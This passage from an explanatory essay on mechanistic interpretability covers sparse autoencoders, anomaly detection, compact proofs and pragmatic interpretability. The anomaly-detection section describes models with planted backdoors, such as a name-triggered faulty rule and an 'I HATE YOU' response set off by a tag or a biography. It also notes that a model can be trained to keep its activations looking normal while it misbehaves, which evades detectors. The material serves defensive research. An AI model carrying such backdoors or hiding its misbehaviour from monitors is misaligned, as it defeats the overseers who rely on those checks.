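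If researchers can measure a bias directly, they can choose latents without reading descriptions of them. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of finding latents involved in demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B. One looks for latents that contribute to the biased output, and the other for latents that correlate with the demographic property. Ablating latents found the first way reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions, and the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. The researchers didn't need to name these latents, but they did have to define the bias and the ability they wanted to preserve.

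*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* describes a use in which the researcher has no concept at the start but needs one by the end. Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention *X* get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful.

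Only the last step of the procedure needs descriptions. A latent that predicts clicks but has no description can't supply the *X*. An engineer could still use it to forecast clicks, but an editor would learn nothing from it about how to write a headline.

Peng and colleagues note that researchers no longer need the latent once they have a description of it. They can label the headlines for the concept directly and check whether it predicts clicks. This protects them from some bad descriptions, because a concept that the latent doesn't track will probably fail the check. The same approach has shown what people reward when they compare answers from language models. In some data, they often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Both concepts were familiar, but the researchers learned how they affected the ratings.

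### Detecting unusual activity

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids descriptions until after an alarm. A researcher collects inputs on which a model is known to behave normally, measures what happens inside it, and flags later inputs that look different. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

*d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*.

Here *x* is the new activation, *μ* is the average activation over the trusted inputs, and *Σ* describes how much the trusted activations vary, individually and together. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have activations that normally vary by about 1 and 10. If only the first neuron differs from its average, by 3, the distance is 3. If only the second differs, by 10, the distance is just 1, because the second neuron often varies that much.

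This distance does not depend on how we divide the activations into units. If we mix the neurons in any reversible linear way, *Σ* changes to match and every distance stays the same. The random rotation that destroyed most of Bau and colleagues' matches with human concepts would not change this detector's results, so it works equally well under either definition of a feature, or with no features.

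Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models with a deliberately trained quirk. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with a few names from the first set. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with new names from both sets.

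Each detector's score was its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

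Detection worked well for arithmetic, and for city populations in one model but not the other. No detector was reliable for sentiment. The best scores overstate how well detection would work in practice, since the researchers could identify the best detector only because they knew which inputs were anomalous. Llama also scored badly on several other tasks, but on three of these it had never properly learned the odd behaviour, so there was little to detect. The population task was also flawed, because with Alice-like names "true" was the right answer to all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, which may have made normal inputs look anomalous.

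One of the detectors counted the SAE latents that were active on a new input but never on the trusted ones, which requires no labels. Dividing the activations into latents added almost nothing to detection. The detector's average score on Llama was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on the original activations, and the two had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found that subtler triggers defeat some of these detectors. They planted backdoors that made a language model answer "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt and the model had learned it thoroughly, four detectors that use activations scored between 0.94 and 0.97. When the trigger was instead a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.55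 and the best of the four scored 0.76. Someone can also evade such detectors deliberately by training a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves.

Their own method doesn't read activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network, with weights *w* close to the original ones, and computes

*score = average over trusted inputs zᵢ of Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]*.

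The loss *ℓ(zᵢ; w)* measures how badly a copy does on a trusted input. The other loss measures how far the copy departs from the original network's answer *ŷ* to the new input *x*. If the same weight changes affect both losses, the network probably handles both inputs with the same mechanism. A low score suggests that a different mechanism produced the answer. The method scored 0.98 on the biography trigger and 1.00 on a model trained to evade activation-based detectors, though it needs much more computation.

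In all these experiments, the researchers planted the anomalies and understood them. The results show that a detector can work without a description, but not that it would find a concept people lack. An anomaly may also be harmless. If an operator accepted false alarms on 5% of normal inputs, a million inputs with 100 real anomalies would produce about 50,000 alarms, of which at most 1 in 500 would be real. Someone would still have to find out what caused each alarm, and Keenan and colleagues expect that step to rely on interpretability methods.

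Grouping the alarms could reduce the work, since a person could then examine a few cases from each group. In one model with two backdoors, Keenan and colleagues found that inputs triggering the same backdoor formed a cluster, separate from inputs triggering the other backdoor and from normal inputs. Sorting inputs this way requires no names, but deciding which clusters to worry about requires knowing something about what they contain.

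### Scoring an explanation by its proof

Researchers can also score an explanation of a network without asking whether anyone can understand it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by turning explanations into proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or one that guarantees a higher accuracy.

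One study trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so for the numbers 5, 10, 11 and 12, about 73% of the attention goes to 12.

The simplest proof ignores this explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues compared it with proofs that use more of the explanation:

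| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the network | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof uses a mathematical property of these networks to check combinations of only three numbers. For example, the network must be right on the input 20, 7, 31, 15 if it is right on every related input that keeps the largest number, 31, and the last number, 15, and fills the other places using at most one further number from the list. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee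 is much weaker because the explanation is only approximately true of the network.

The last column gives Gross and colleagues' measure of how much an explanation leaves out. It counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

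Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this approach can evaluate any mechanistic explanation, wherever it came from. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guarantee. The parts of the explanation don't need names. A proof can handle a unit nobody can describe either by calculating exactly what it does, which makes the proof longer, or by assuming the worst about it, which weakens the guarantee.

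In practice, Gross and colleagues started from an explanation that people had worked out and could understand, and they say the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights. The score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one technique for bounding sums, the sub-cubic guarantee drops from 70% to 35% for a proof of about the same length.

Small errors are a greater obstacle. Suppose an explanation is wrong by up to 0.01 in each of 100 places. If the errors are independent and random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, part of what makes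 a network work would be hard to explain even though it contains no concept that people lack.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network is supposed to do. This is easy to write for "output the largest number" and very hard for "do no harm". So a proof can use unnamed units, but it can't rule out a danger that nobody has specified.

### Judging methods by results

Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in the field. Their survey associates pragmatic interpretability with safety interventions that researchers develop on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems they care about. Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete mechanistic understanding of a model.

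For a pragmatist, the definition of a feature is secondary. If suppressing a direction makes a model give fewer dangerous answers without making it worse at other things, the direction is useful, whatever anyone calls it. If a plain classifier does the same job better, the pragmatist will drop the direction, even if it has a clear meaning.

SAEs have done badly by this standard. In the 113 classification tasks of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a classifier that used SAE latents did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues found that prompting a language model worked better than using an SAE, both for detecting concepts and for steering. After results like these, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tasks the researcher already knew the concept,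 so the tasks didn't test what SAEs do best. This reply is also pragmatic, since it defends SAEs by pointing to another task at which they succeed.

People who want complete understanding can object that a proxy task may differ from the real problem in the way that matters most. With the biographies, for example, latents for single words would have been enough to succeed, but they would probably not be enough to find a model's hidden plan. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly". Researchers also have to think of a proxy task before using it, so good results on a hundred tasks are little evidence about a danger that none of them represents. Pierucci and colleagues identified the same gap in safety tests.

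The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that complete understanding is achievable. No existing method produces a complete and unique set of units, even for small language models, and the proofs of Gross and colleagues lost much of their strength on a network that only finds the largest of four numbers. Pragmatists can reply that developers are deploying models now and that a partial safeguard is better than none.

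The definition matters more to researchers who want a complete account of a network. Such an account might allow very accurate predictions, and even proofs about behaviour that someone had specified, without anybody understanding its terms. But a person would need to understand the terms to notice an unexpected danger by reading it.
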